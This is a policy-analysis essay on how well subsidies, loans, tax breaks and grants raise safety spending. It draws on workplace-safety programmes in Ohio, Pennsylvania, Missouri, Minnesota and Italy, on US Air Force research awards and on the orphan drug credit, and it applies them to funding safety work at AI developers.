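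A lower tax rate also lets a company keep more of the profit from producing more, which could distract managers from safety and cancel out the benefit of the cash. The 2004 tax holiday applied only to foreign profits, mostly ones already earned, so it gave companies cash without this incentive to produce more. That could explain why injuries fell after the holiday but not after the state tax cuts. The difference in size could explain it equally well, and neither study can show which explanation is right.

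Accelerated depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment from its taxable profit sooner. Suppose a company paying 35% tax buys a machine for $100. If it deducts $20 a year for five years, it saves $7 in tax each year. If it deducts the whole $100 at once, it saves $35 in the first year and nothing afterwards. The total is the same, but deducting it all at once is in effect an interest-free loan of $28 from the government, repaid in four yearly payments of $7. The loan is worth only about $5 to a company that can borrow freely at 9%, but a company that can't borrow at all gets the use of the full $28.

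Zwick and Mahon (2013) found in *Do Financial Frictions Amplify Fiscal Policy?* that companies respond to immediate cash. They analysed tax changes affecting more than 120,000 American firms and estimated that faster deductions raised equipment investment by 18.5% between 2001 and 2004 and by 31.2% between 2008 and 2010. Financially constrained firms responded more than others. Tax Foundation's *Expensing leads to more investment and higher employment* cites lower estimates of 10.4% and 16.9% for the same periods.

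These figures measure investment in equipment, not safety. A new machine may replace one with worse guards, or it may be an additional machine that needs another operator. Faster deductions also do not subsidise training or supervision, since a company can normally deduct wages in the year it pays them. Such deductions therefore favour safety equipment over measures that take up employees' time.

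### The grant inside a cheap loan

A public loan relieves a financing constraint in the same way as cash, except that the firm has to repay it. If the interest rate is below what a bank would charge, the loan also contains a grant. Suppose a government lends a firm £100 million for five years at 4%, all due at the end, and a bank would have charged 9%. The firm saves £5 million a year in interest. Discounted at 9%, those savings are worth £19.4 million today.

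A firm that could not have borrowed at 9% gains more from the same loan. If its next-cheapest funding costs *r* a year, the loan is worth £100 million × (*r* − 0.04) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−5) ÷ *r* to the firm.

| Cost of the firm's next-cheapest money | Value of the £100 million loan to the firm |
|---|---|
| 4% | £0 |
| 9% | £19.4 million |
| 15% | £36.9 million |
| 20% | £47.8 million |

The cost to the public does not rise in the same way. If 9% is a fair price for the risk that the firm will not repay, the loan costs the government about £19 million, even if the government can borrow at 4%. Any measure of additionality should use this figure as the public cost, not the £100 million lent. If the loan raised the firm's safety spending by £30 million, the additionality ratio would be about 1.5, not 0.3.

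A public loan is therefore most useful to a firm that banks refuse or overcharge for reasons other than a real risk of default. The government can give such a firm a large benefit at a moderate cost. But a firm that can borrow freely will take a cheap loan for safety equipment it was going to buy anyway, keep the £19.4 million, and spend no more on safety unless the loan's earmark requires more safety spending than the firm had planned.

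Repayment also harms safety. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, higher debt was followed by more injuries over the next two years. At that rate, a loan equal to 5% of a firm's assets would go with about 1.3% more injuries, before counting any benefit from what the loan paid for. The lender's behaviour may also matter. Banks usually attach financial conditions to a loan, called covenants, such as a limit on the borrower's total debt. If a firm breaks one, the bank gains power over how the firm runs its business. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), pressure from creditors to cut costs after a breach makes workplaces less safe. A public lender could avoid this by requiring, in its loan terms, that a borrower in trouble protect its safety budget.

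These findings concern ordinary commercial debt, so they are only indirect evidence about public loans for safety. The effect of such loans can be hard to judge. Congress required many American railways to install positive train control, which automatically brakes a train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. A federal programme then lent New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority money to install it. The loan could have brought the installation forward or helped the railway avoid cuts elsewhere, but it would be wrong to credit the loan with every accident the system prevented, because the law already required the system.

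The pandemic produced a much larger set of loans with a weak link to safety. The US Paycheck Protection Program lent money to small firms and could later forgive the debt, which turned the loan into a grant. Sokol and Fonte (2021) point out that the application form contained a little-noticed clause in which borrowers certified that they would comply with federal workplace safety rules for the life of the loan. The clause formally set a threshold, but only at the level the law already required, so it could have changed the behaviour only of firms that were breaking the law and expected someone to check. The government's early 2021 rule on loan forgiveness did not address the clause.

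### Whether AI developers lack money or motive

The largest AI developers do not look short of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their planned stock market listings. Nobody has independently checked this projection, and the money would come from people made rich by AI, not from the companies' budgets. Still, companies whose shares could support donations on that scale should be able to raise enough money for a few more safety tests.

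Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, concludes that frontier developers can finance safety work but allocate too few resources to it. His main example is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, he says, later gave the team only 1% to 2%. He compares developers with large drug companies, which were also rich when the US government offered them a tax credit for research into rare diseases. He thinks a similar credit for safety research would influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers.

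If Arbel is right, general support for these developers would do very little for safety. Suppose a government gave OpenAI free computing power and the company divided it as Arbel says it divided its own. The safety team would receive between 1% and 2%, so the additionality ratio would be 0.01 to 0.02. The real ratio could be higher, since other teams also work on safety and a company might not divide new resources as it divided the old ones. One broken promise is also weak evidence about a whole industry. But it fits the pattern at the mines, where rising prices increased injuries most at companies that had other sources of cash. Similarly, a developer whose models are in high demand gives up more revenue for each engineer and hour of computing it assigns to safety.

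Arbel's claim could stop being true even for the largest developers. A company that relies on new investment to cover its costs can run short of money quickly if investors lose confidence. Its managers might then cut safety spending to protect the next product. Emergency support could prevent some of those cuts. A stock market listing would give a developer more ways to raise money but might not make it safer. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines worsened sharply under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. If lack of money had been the main obstacle to safety in those mines, access to the stock market should have helped.

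A financing constraint is more plausible for smaller developers. According to CDC's *Small Business Safety and Health*, owners of small businesses in other industries often say that they cannot afford recommended safety programmes, though an owner with no interest in safety may also prefer to blame the budget. A small AI developer might want to pay for outside tests of a model, perhaps because its customers insist on them, but need its last funds to finish the product. An unconditional grant could then pay for the tests, but the developer would be just as free to spend it on a larger model.

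Open-weight projects publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run it. Some belong to large technology companies, and Arbel's argument applies to them as it does to any rich developer. Volunteer and university projects that give their models away have little revenue to fund tests or repay a loan. They also suffer little of the harm when somebody else misuses their models, so they may lack a motive for testing as well as the money.

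Arbel's distinction matters least for organisations that work only on safety. A start-up that only tests other companies' models will spend most of any grant on testing, whatever the conditions. Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in with one other organisation to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, shows how such work can depend on outside money. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that further money of this kind depends on the AI companies' listings. A fall in those companies' value could therefore reduce the funds for outside scrutiny just as the companies were also looking for savings. Public support would make organisations like Redwood less dependent on the fortunes of the companies they investigate. If private donors responded by giving their money to something else, however, total funding would rise by less than the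 amount of public support.

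## Grants and rebates for workplace and transport safety

Some accident insurers and governments pay part of the price of a particular machine, guard or transmitter instead of giving firms general support. They seldom find out how much this achieves. Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella report in *Risk management systems for occupational safety and health* that almost no studies evaluate policies to promote workplace safety, and that most countries rely on rules and inspections and make little use of financial incentives.

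### Ohio's matching grants

The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, a state-run insurer, covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Since 1999 it has offered Safety Intervention Grants for equipment such as lifting tables, machine guards and slip-resistant floors. When an employer applies, one of the bureau's consultants visits the site, assesses its safety, reviews five years of injury claims and may recommend further changes. The consultant also helps the employer develop the proposal. Between 2003 and 2009 the bureau accepted about 84% of applications.

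In the first ten years, the bureau paid between two and four dollars for every dollar from the employer, up to $40,000 per grant. At four to one, a $50,000 machine cost the employer $10,000. A consultant verified that the equipment was fully installed. From 2003, employers also had to report the claims and working hours of the employees who would benefit from the equipment, for the two years before installation and every quarter for two years after.

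Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*, used these reports to evaluate the grants of 468 employers. Claims among the affected employees fell by 66% (with a margin of error from 42% to 81%), beyond a background decline of 11% a year. Claims for injuries that kept people off work fell by 78%, and the cost of claims per employee fell by 81%. Claims fell by 80% at employers with fewer than 100 staff and by 53% at larger ones.

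These figures cover only the employees who worked with the new equipment. Those employees made up 35% of the workforce at a typical small employer and 15% at a typical large one, and their claim rate before the grant was well below their colleagues'. A 66% fall in this group's claims would therefore reduce a small employer's total claims by roughly 16% and a large employer's by about 6%.

The evaluation had no control group. Wurzelbacher and colleagues estimated the background trend from the participants, which works reasonably well because the installations were spread over several years. But anything else that changed when an employer installed the equipment, such as the consultant's visit, counts as an effect of the grant. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of money, advice and reporting, and the money may have mattered less than the advice.

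Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall, especially because for most of the period the bureau accepted only employers with a recent claim that the equipment could have prevented. A typical group of 18 affected workers would average about two claims in two years. Leaving out the groups with none raises the average to 2.3, so this rule alone could produce an apparent fall of about 14%. That is much less than the 66% fall, although employers may also have applied after an unusually bad spell. Wurzelbacher and colleagues point out that claims kept falling throughout the two years after installation, whereas regression to the mean would have produced a single drop.

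A gradual fall could also mean that employers became less careful about reporting claims. If an employer left out a claim from the affected group, it should have appeared among the other employees' claims, which did not change significantly. At small employers, under-reporting large enough to explain the whole result would have raised the other employees' claim rate by about a quarter, more than the data allow. At large employers, it would have raised the rate by only about 6%, which the data cannot rule out.

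Ventilation grants provide another check on whether enthusiastic employers simply reported fewer claims after any grant. If they had, claims should have fallen after these grants too, but they did not. Better ventilation was not expected to reduce claims itself, because polluted air seldom leads to a claim within two years. However, only eight employers received a ventilation grant.

If the fall in costs is real, the insurer may have recovered its money fairly quickly. In a typical year of the programme, claims before the grants cost it about $230 a year per affected worker. An 81% reduction would save about $3,400 a year in a group of 18. The average grant was about $21,000, so the insurer would recover it in about six years. But these costs include only what the insurer had paid within 30 months of the start of the year of the injury. The eventual cost may be about three times as high,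 in which case the insurer would recover the grant in about two years.

A state insurer can wait that long because its customers can leave only by closing or insuring themselves. A commercial insurer sells policies for a year at a time, so if it pays for safety equipment, a rival may collect the savings. Wurzelbacher and colleagues suggest that a commercial insurer could require employers to repay the grant if they leave.

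According to the CDC, the US public health agency, Ohio quadrupled the programme's annual budget in 2014, partly because of this evaluation, and Missouri and Texas developed similar programmes. From 2014 on, Ohio paid $75 million to more than 2,500 employers. The CDC also cites a study in which RAND, a research organisation, associated the Ohio research with $4 million to $7 million a year in avoided compensation costs between 2013 and 2017. The reliability of that estimate depends on how strong the evidence is that the grants prevented injuries.

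### Pennsylvania's discount and other state schemes

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given firms a 5% discount on their workers' compensation premiums if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. This is a threshold-conditioned subsidy. A firm with a $100,000 premium saves $5,000 a year and can spend the money as it likes, as long as the committee stays certified.

Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, matched participating firms with similar firms that had not joined. Injury rates fell no faster at the participating firms than at the others. Many participating firms did not meet the programme's requirements, such as training committee members. Injuries fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly, and Liu and colleagues conclude that poor compliance hid any overall effect. They may be right,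 but firms that train their committees properly may also be better run in other ways, and their injuries might have fallen without the programme.

The Ohio and Pennsylvania evaluations used different methods, and Pennsylvania's was stricter, so their results don't establish that equipment grants work and discounts don't. Firms with high injury rates were more likely to join the Pennsylvania programme, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have shown a fall there too. Nobody knows how much of Ohio's 66% fall would remain after a comparison with similar firms that received no grant. Equipment does have an advantage, because an inspector can see whether a machine guard is in place, while a committee may do little in practice.

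Results can look impressive without such a comparison, as they do in Missouri. *Data Shows Safety Grants Work to Reduce Injuries* (2020), from the insurer MEM, reports that 192 employers with safety grants had 214 claims in the two years before the grant and 12 after it, a fall of 94%. The 12 are claims "in the areas addressed by their grant-funded equipment", but MEM does not say whether the 214 are limited in the same way. It also does not say how long it followed the employers after the grant. The programme began in August 2016, and employers that received their equipment after mid-2018 could not yet have had two full years with it.

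Suppose that 40% of the earlier claims concerned hazards that the equipment addressed, and that employers had owned it for one year on average. The proper comparison would then be between about 43 claims and 12, a fall of 72%. Luck and the general decline in claims would still account for some of that fall. The true effect may be substantial, but MEM's figures are not enough to measure it.

Minnesota pays half the cost, up to $10,000, of equipment recommended by a safety inspection. It funds the grants from fines on employers and insurers that break the workers' compensation rules. Tiffany's (2005) master's thesis, *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Minnesota Safety Grant Program*, reports a notable fall in lost working days among construction firms with grants. The thesis uses all the state's contractors as the baseline, although firms that seek a grant may differ from the rest in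 many ways, and it does not adjust claim numbers for changes in firm size.

Minnesota's rules also exclude some of the firms that most need help, because an employer must show that it can afford its half of the cost. This requirement protects the state from unfinished projects, but it rules out a firm that wants a machine guard and can't raise $5,000.

### Italy's click day

Italy runs a far larger programme and allocates its grants almost by lottery. INAIL, the national accident insurer, has financed safety projects worth about €3 billion since 2010 through its ISI scheme. KANBrief (2024) puts the available funding at several hundred million euros a year. The scheme is mainly for small firms in dangerous industries. It pays 40% to 65% of the cost of safer machinery, building work or better safety management, but only for improvements that go beyond legal requirements.

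A firm first describes itself and its project on an online form, which calculates a score. If the score is high enough, the firm may compete on the "click day", when INAIL accepts applications in order of arrival until each region's budget runs out, which takes minutes or even seconds. INAIL then checks the winning firms' documents, the firms carry out their projects, and INAIL pays them after a second check. The whole process can take two years.

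A firm that clicked a few seconds too late probably resembles one that clicked in time, so the losers should make a good comparison group. The click day may still favour firms with faster connections or experienced consultants. A more serious problem is that many winners are never paid, because they give up or fail one of INAIL's checks. According to Dettmann and colleagues, this happened to 51% of winners in 2011 and 29% in 2015. The winners that are paid may be better organised than the rest, so comparing them with the losers is no longer like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery.

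Castaldo, Ragazzi and Sella (2023) evaluate the 2013 grants for machinery in *È possibile incentivare la sicurezza sui luoghi di lavoro?* They study limited companies and similar corporate firms, comparing the change in injury rates between 2011–2013 and 2015–2019 for grant recipients with the change for click-day losers that looked likely to have passed INAIL's checks. The grants reduced injuries by 230 to 340 a year per 100,000 employees, relative to the losers. A check on 2011 and 2012 supported this result by finding no effect before the grants, which would have pointed to some other cause.

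In a firm with 15 employees, this amounts to one fewer injury every 20 to 29 years. If the firm received the maximum grant of €130,000 and the machine lasted 20 years, the state would pay between about €127,000 and €188,000 for each injury prevented. Smaller grants would cost less per injury prevented if they worked equally well. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as less noise, whose effect on workers' health may take decades to appear.

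Two features of the programme could distort the comparison, in opposite directions. Castaldo and colleagues report that some winners carried out the project but were never paid, so they leave unpaid winners out of the comparison, although the hope of a grant may have led these firms to invest. Losers can also apply again the next year. A firm that would otherwise have bought a new machine at once may wait for another chance at a grant, and its injury rate will stay higher in the meantime. The difference between winners and losers then includes harm the programme caused by making losers wait.

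### When accident rates fall but accidents do not

ISI also pays consultants' and certification fees for firms that adopt a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. Dettmann, Ragazzi and Sella (2025), in *Evaluating incentives for investments to enhance occupational safety and health*, followed 7,801 local units of firms that had applied for such grants between 2012 and 2016. They first compared units that received a grant with units that lost on the click day. Their estimates varied too much between methods to be reliable, and they concluded that the analysis had to account for the winners that had dropped out.

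They then used the click day to estimate the effect. In its simplest form, this method compares all winners, paid or not, with all losers, and divides the difference by the share of winners that received the money. If winners had six fewer accidents per 1,000 workers and 60% of them were paid, the estimated effect on paid firms would be ten fewer accidents per 1,000 workers. The method keeps the near-randomness of the click day but assumes that winning has no effect on firms that are never paid. If some unpaid firms improved their safety because they expected a grant, the method counts their improvement as an effect on paid firms and overstates the grant's effect.

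With this method, serious accidents per employee fell by about 27% and other accidents per employee by about 59%, but the number of accidents fell in neither category. The funded firms may have hired more workers, which would spread the same number of accidents over a larger workforce. Each worker would then be in less danger if the new employees did similar work, but if they were office staff, the rate would fall without making anybody safer. When Dettmann and colleagues took account of the firms' finances, the fall in serious accidents per employee shrank to about 21%, and the fall in other accidents per employee was no longer statistically significant.

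Growth among funded firms would be consistent with research on the grants' other effects. Barile, Forti and colleagues found in *Causal impact evaluation of occupational safety policies on firms' default* that Italian safety grants did most to prevent failure among firms that had recently been performing badly. They suggest that the extra cash may have kept these firms alive. A safety grant provides extra cash only if the firm would otherwise have paid for at least part of the project itself. But better machinery might also have made the firms more productive, so their survival does not prove that the grants replaced their own spending.

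### How many firms would have bought the equipment anyway

A machine is usually an all-or-nothing purchase, which makes the additionality ratio easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of the price that the grant covers and *d* the share of recipients that would have bought the same machine without it. If each firm's other safety spending stays the same,

additionality ratio = (1 − *d*) ÷ *m*

Economists call *d* the deadweight share. If no recipient would have bought the machine without the grant, Ohio's three-to-one match has a ratio of 1.33, because each $30,000 grant leads to a $40,000 purchase. The ratio falls to 1 if a quarter of recipients would have bought it anyway, and to 0.67 if half would have.

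| Grant | Share of price covered | Highest possible ratio | Deadweight share at which the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, four to one | 80% | 1.25 | 20% |
| Ohio, three to one | 75% | 1.33 | 25% |
| Ohio, two to one | 67% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Italy, highest rate | 65% | 1.54 | 35% |
| Minnesota and Missouri | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| Italy, lowest rate | 40% | 2.5 | 60% |

The table does not show that small grants are better, because a generous grant should attract more firms that would not otherwise have bought the machine, which should lower its deadweight share. If the deadweight share were 20% for Ohio's three-to-one match and 60% for Minnesota's 50% match, Ohio's ratio would be 1.07 and Minnesota's 0.8. Neither state's evaluation measured this share.

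Refunding past purchases makes deadweight almost certain. During the pandemic, MEM let employers apply in July and August 2020 for help with items they had bought as early as 18 March. The grant could not have caused those earlier purchases unless the employer had expected it. Such a refund may be a reasonable way to help firms through a crisis, but as a safety subsidy it works like an untargeted grant.

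Other rules are meant to limit deadweight. Italy does not fund purchases needed to meet legal minimums, since a law-abiding firm would have to make them anyway. But some firms may have commercial reasons to make voluntary improvements too. Dettmann and colleagues suspect that some applicants want a safety certificate mainly to compete for public contracts, and would renew it without a grant. They planned to investigate this using the national register of certified firms.

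Grants may also go to firms that already take safety seriously. Castaldo and colleagues describe a survey that scored firms on how well they understood and practised workplace safety. Firms that had received ISI money scored highest, followed by firms that had never applied, and then by firms that had applied but not been admitted. The survey took place after the grants, so the programme may have raised the recipients' scores. But INAIL's checks could also have favoured well-organised firms, in which case much of the money would have gone to the firms that needed it least.

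The click day would make it fairly easy to measure deadweight, meaning purchases that firms would have made without the grant. If 100 firms lost by a few seconds and 40 of them bought the machine within two years, about 40% of similar winners would probably have bought it without the grant. Dettmann and colleagues warn that purchases by the losers make the effect of the treatment look smaller than it is. This is true of the machine's effect, because both groups then contain firms that own one. But an estimate of the grant's effect should count the losers' purchases, because the grant did not cause purchases that winners would have made anyway.

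### Equipment that the law already requires

When the law requires a safety device, a law-abiding firm will fit it with or without a subsidy. The subsidy mainly changes when the firm fits it and who pays.

Some safety rebates in farming and transport accompany a legal requirement to fit the equipment, and others do not. In New York, most farmers may legally keep using an old tractor without roll-over protection, a frame or cab that keeps the tractor from crushing its driver if it overturns. A rebate there pays part of the cost of fitting it. In the Australian state of Victoria, a rebate accompanied a legal duty to fit the protection. From 2020, the US government required aircraft in most busy airspace to carry ADS-B transmitters, which broadcast an aircraft's position. In the years before the deadline, it offered owners of small aircraft a rebate for fitting one.

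Suppose a device costs £2,000 and lasts 20 years, and the state gives 1,000 owners a rebate of £500 each. Of these, 600 would have bought the device this year anyway. Without the rebate, the other 400 would never have bought it unless a legal requirement took effect in two years, in which case they would have bought it then.

| | Voluntary | Required in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Additional devices this year | 400 | 400 |
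| Additional devices after two years | 400 | 0 |
| Additional years of protection | 8,000 | 800 |
| Public cost per additional year | £62.50 | £625 |

An evaluation after one year would find an additionality ratio of 1.6 whether or not the device later becomes compulsory, since £500,000 of public money has led to £800,000 of extra purchases. After the deadline, the ratio would still be 1.6 if the device is voluntary but 0 if it is compulsory. Each year of additional protection also costs the state ten times as much if the device becomes compulsory, because the subsidy then adds two years of protection instead of 20. That may still be worth paying if the device prevents deaths, but the state should claim credit only for the two years.

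Most of the rebate under a requirement is a net gain to owners. An owner who can earn or save 9% a year on the money loses about £317 by buying a £2,000 device two years early. A £500 rebate covers that loss and leaves the owner £183 better off. The 600 owners who had already planned to buy this year gain the whole £500.

There can still be good reasons to subsidise a legal duty. If every owner waits until the last month, workshops can't fit all the devices in time, so a rebate that expires early helps by spreading out the work. It may also make a costly law seem fairer to those who must obey it. A subsidy has a lasting effect if many owners would otherwise break the law, which is more likely on remote farms than at airports, where controllers can see which aircraft are transmitting. If a quarter of the 400 owners in the example would have ignored the requirement, the rebate would permanently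 add 100 devices, and the long-run ratio would be 0.4.

An owner can also obey the law by scrapping the old machine. A farmer who has to put a frame on a 40-year-old tractor may instead buy a newer one with a frame and better brakes. A rebate could lead the farmer to keep the old tractor. The number of frames would rise, but the farm might have a less safe tractor than it would have had without the rebate.

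The same reasoning applied to the public loan for automatic train brakes, which New York's railways had to install anyway. If a law already required AI developers to run safety tests, a subsidy for such tests would likewise pay mostly for ones they had to run.

### What the evaluations did not measure

The workplace evaluations measured claims or injuries because insurers already collect these figures. None of the results includes a firm's total safety spending before and after a grant, so they don't directly show whether grants replaced money firms would have spent anyway.

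Ohio's data offer an indirect check on whether employers paid for their share of the equipment by spending less on safety elsewhere. If they had, claims among their other employees should have risen. After adjusting for the downward trend, these claims were 6% higher after the grants, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 12% to a rise of 29%. Large cuts in safety spending that quickly caused injuries therefore seem unlikely. Smaller cuts, or cuts whose effects took more than two years to appear, could easily have gone unnoticed.

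The evaluations also compared firms with a grant to firms without one, or to the same firms before it, but not to firms that received the same sum in cash. The American tax holiday of 2004 did give companies cash, and injuries then fell by 2.4%. That figure cannot be compared with Ohio's 66% because it covers whole workplaces of large companies, while Ohio's covers small groups of workers beside a new machine. The amount of money per worker was also very different.

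A fair test would randomly assign eligible applicants to three groups. One would get a grant for equipment, another the same sum in cash, and the third nothing until the trial ended. The evaluator would record every firm's total safety spending and its injuries. If the first two groups bought about the same amount of safety equipment, the condition on the grant would have added little, and the state could save the cost of checking it. INAIL already has more eligible applicants than it can fund and chooses among them almost at random, so it would need to add only the cash group and the spending records.

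## Directed and open subsidies for research and development

A government cannot specify a research result in detail in advance, as it can a machine guard. When it pays for safety research, it therefore has to decide how closely to direct firms. It can name a problem or even a product, or it can let firms propose projects they think are worthwhile. The workplace programmes offer no comparison of these approaches, but evaluations of subsidies for research and development (R&D) do, and safety research is a kind of R&D.

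### Air Force awards with and without a set topic

The closest comparison comes from the US Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which eleven federal agencies fund research at small firms. For years, the Air Force set narrow topics, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open competition, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, and an award on a set topic paid about $150,000 for nine.

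In both competitions, evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the proposals with the highest total scores until the money ran out. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used this cut-off to compare winners with losers among 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the programme. They followed the firms until January 2023. Rathje works for the Air Force, but officials would have found it hard to rig the comparison, because the evaluators scored independently and 81% of applicants had at least one score consistent with the opposite result.

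The table shows how much winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Award on a set topic | Open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | −8.6, not statistically significant | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | No effect | About +12 |
| Patent | A fall, weakly significant | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-average originality | No effect | +7 |
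| Another award from the programme | A rise, weakly significant | No effect |

The margins of error are wide, but the pattern held when Howell and colleagues looked only at the two firms on either side of each cut-off. The set topics had done no better before the open competition began, so it did not simply take away their best projects. At $50,000 each, 100 open awards would cost $5 million and lead to military contracts for about 11 more firms, or roughly $440,000 per additional firm. This excludes the larger second-stage awards that winners could apply for. A hundred awards on set topics would cost $15 million and lead to no additional firms getting a contract.

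### Why the open awards did better

The open competition attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley. These firms might have made better use of any award. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied first for a set topic and later to the open competition. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after they controlled for the firms' age, size and technology, so the type of applicant may explain more of that result.

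They also compared the set topics with each other. Some topics were looser than others and drew more varied proposals. Winning an award on a looser topic led to more patents, and more original ones, than winning on a narrow topic. Applicants may still have differed in ways the data do not record. On the most cautious assumptions, such differences could explain about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital.

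The most likely explanation is that the Air Force did not know what was available. Firms know what their technology can do, but officials who write a narrow topic can ask only for things they have already thought of. The open competition let firms offer products the Air Force had not considered, which they were developing for civilian customers. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, won its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. One company is weak evidence about the average firm, but Anduril's later contracts show why a firm might put a lot of effort into a $50,000 project.

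Narrow topics may also create firms that live on awards. A firm that has learned to write reports for the programme can earn a steady income without selling anything to the armed forces or anyone else. This would explain why winning on a set topic seemed to lead to more awards and fewer patents. An earlier study by Howell found that the Department of Energy's awards in the same programme did help firms. That department sets broader topics, and more of its winners are new to the programme.

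### What venture capital and patents do not measure

Unlike tax cuts or cheap loans, the open competition was a targeted subsidy, because a winner had to look for a use in the Air Force and spend the award on that work. The comparison is therefore between two targeted subsidies, one that specified the product and one that specified only the customer. It provides no direct evidence about giving firms money to use as they like. The open competition's closest equivalent in safety would be a competition for any idea that might prevent accidents, with no list of approved devices.

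The outcomes measured also suit the Air Force better than they would suit a safety agency. Venture capitalists invest when they expect a firm to make money, and much of the value of safety earns the firm nothing. If an AI start-up won an award for safety research and then raised $20 million, it might have found a better way to detect dangerous behaviour or used the award to build a more attractive product. The evaluation would record the same success in both cases. Patents have the same problem, since a firm can patent a technique that makes a model more capable but no safer.

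Comparing winners with losers also misses the effect of a set topic on the firms that lose. When the Air Force asks for a new coating, a dozen or so firms may spend weeks thinking about coatings before anyone wins. If the losers continue that work, the topic has redirected their research too, and the difference between winners and losers will understate the topic's effect. Howell and colleagues did not set out to measure what firms worked on.

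Still, the set topics did badly even by a military standard. The armed forces can use technology from the programme only through a later contract, and winning an award on a set topic did not make such a contract more likely. Some projects may have been useful because they showed that an idea would not work, a benefit that later contracts would not reflect. But an agency cannot assume that describing a product in detail will get it a usable one.

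The open competition also depended on a wealthy customer. Howell and colleagues think that firms and their investors responded to the prospect of large military contracts later. Many safety techniques have no such customer, so an open competition for them might draw proposals mainly for the kinds of safety that already sell.

### How much research the average subsidy adds

Most evaluations of R&D subsidies have a simpler aim than the Air Force study. They test whether firms spend more on research, and their results vary a great deal. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) analysed 52 firm-level studies published since 2000 using meta-regression, a statistical method that treats each earlier estimate as one observation to help explain why the estimates differ. A later paper, *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, reports that about 40% to 45% of estimates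 in existing reviews show either no additionality or displacement.

Economists who study R&D often use "additionality" for money that a firm adds on top of the grant, so a finding of no additionality may not be as bad as it sounds. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini used the word this way in their study of manufacturers in the largest EU countries from 2007 to 2009. Subsidised firms did not replace their own research money with public money, but they did not add any either, so the study found no additionality. Each public euro still raised total research spending by about a euro. As defined here, the additionality ratio was therefore about 1, well above the 0.1 that simple theory predicts for a grant that acts as cash.

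Many firms had trouble borrowing during the financial crisis between 2007 and 2009, so a grant may have paid for research that they would otherwise have cut. In better times, the same firms might have used more of the grant money in place of their own. The published estimates may also be too favourable if researchers and journals are less interested in subsidies that had no effect.

A ratio near 1 is a reasonable starting guess for a research grant with conditions, but it measures spending, not the amount of research. If a country has only a few hundred people who can do a certain kind of safety research, a subsidy may mostly raise their salaries. Total spending would rise by the full amount of the grant, but research hours would hardly change until more people had trained for the work.

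### Large companies that take the money

Firm size seems to make a large difference, at least for subsidies meant to create jobs. In *Some causal effects of an industrial policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied a British programme that paid part of the cost of investment projects in poorer areas. European rules determined which areas qualified and for how much, and changes to these rules let the researchers separate the effect of the subsidy from the effect of the problems that had made an area eligible. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%.

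All of this increase came from small firms. Large firms accepted the subsidies but did not expand. An earlier version of the paper, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, gives firms with more than 150 employees as an example of "large" firms.

The programme had rules that should have prevented this. According to What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy, a firm had to pay 65% of a project's cost itself and show in advance how the project would create jobs. With a grant of 35%, the additionality ratio is 2.9 if no recipient would have gone ahead without the money and 0 if all of them would have. It is much harder for an official to check whether a company would have built a new factory anyway than whether the factory will employ 200 people. A large company may also have several planned projects and can choose the one that best meets the criteria. Large companies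 can usually borrow more easily too, so a shortage of money is less likely to have held the project back.

Frontier developers employ far more than 150 people. If they respond like the large British companies, government help with building data centres or hiring engineers would probably change their plans little. This agrees with the earlier argument that such companies are not short of money for safety. But British manufacturers differ greatly from AI developers, and the programme paid for buildings and machines.

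Criscuolo and colleagues measured whether companies grew, whereas a safety funder wants to know whether they did more safety work. Suppose a subsidy persuades a developer to move 50 engineers from product work to safety. The developer's total employment stays the same, so a study of jobs would find no effect, although the subsidy did what the government intended. The result for large companies is therefore strong evidence against general support, but weaker evidence against subsidies that lower the price of safety relative to other work. The American tax credit for rare-disease drugs is a better guide to those subsidies.

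### The orphan drug credit

A drug trial costs about as much for a disease with 20,000 patients as for one with two million, but a drug for the rarer disease will earn much less. Companies therefore neglected many rare diseases, and people called the missing treatments "orphan drugs". The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered companies a tax credit of 50% of the cost of clinical trials for such drugs.

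At first, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable to qualify. This was the right condition in theory, since it would have excluded drugs that companies were going to develop anyway, but proving it was so difficult and expensive that companies hardly responded. In 1984 Congress replaced it with a simple threshold, under which a disease counted as rare if it affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a government report that called the number arbitrary and traced it to the estimated prevalence of narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

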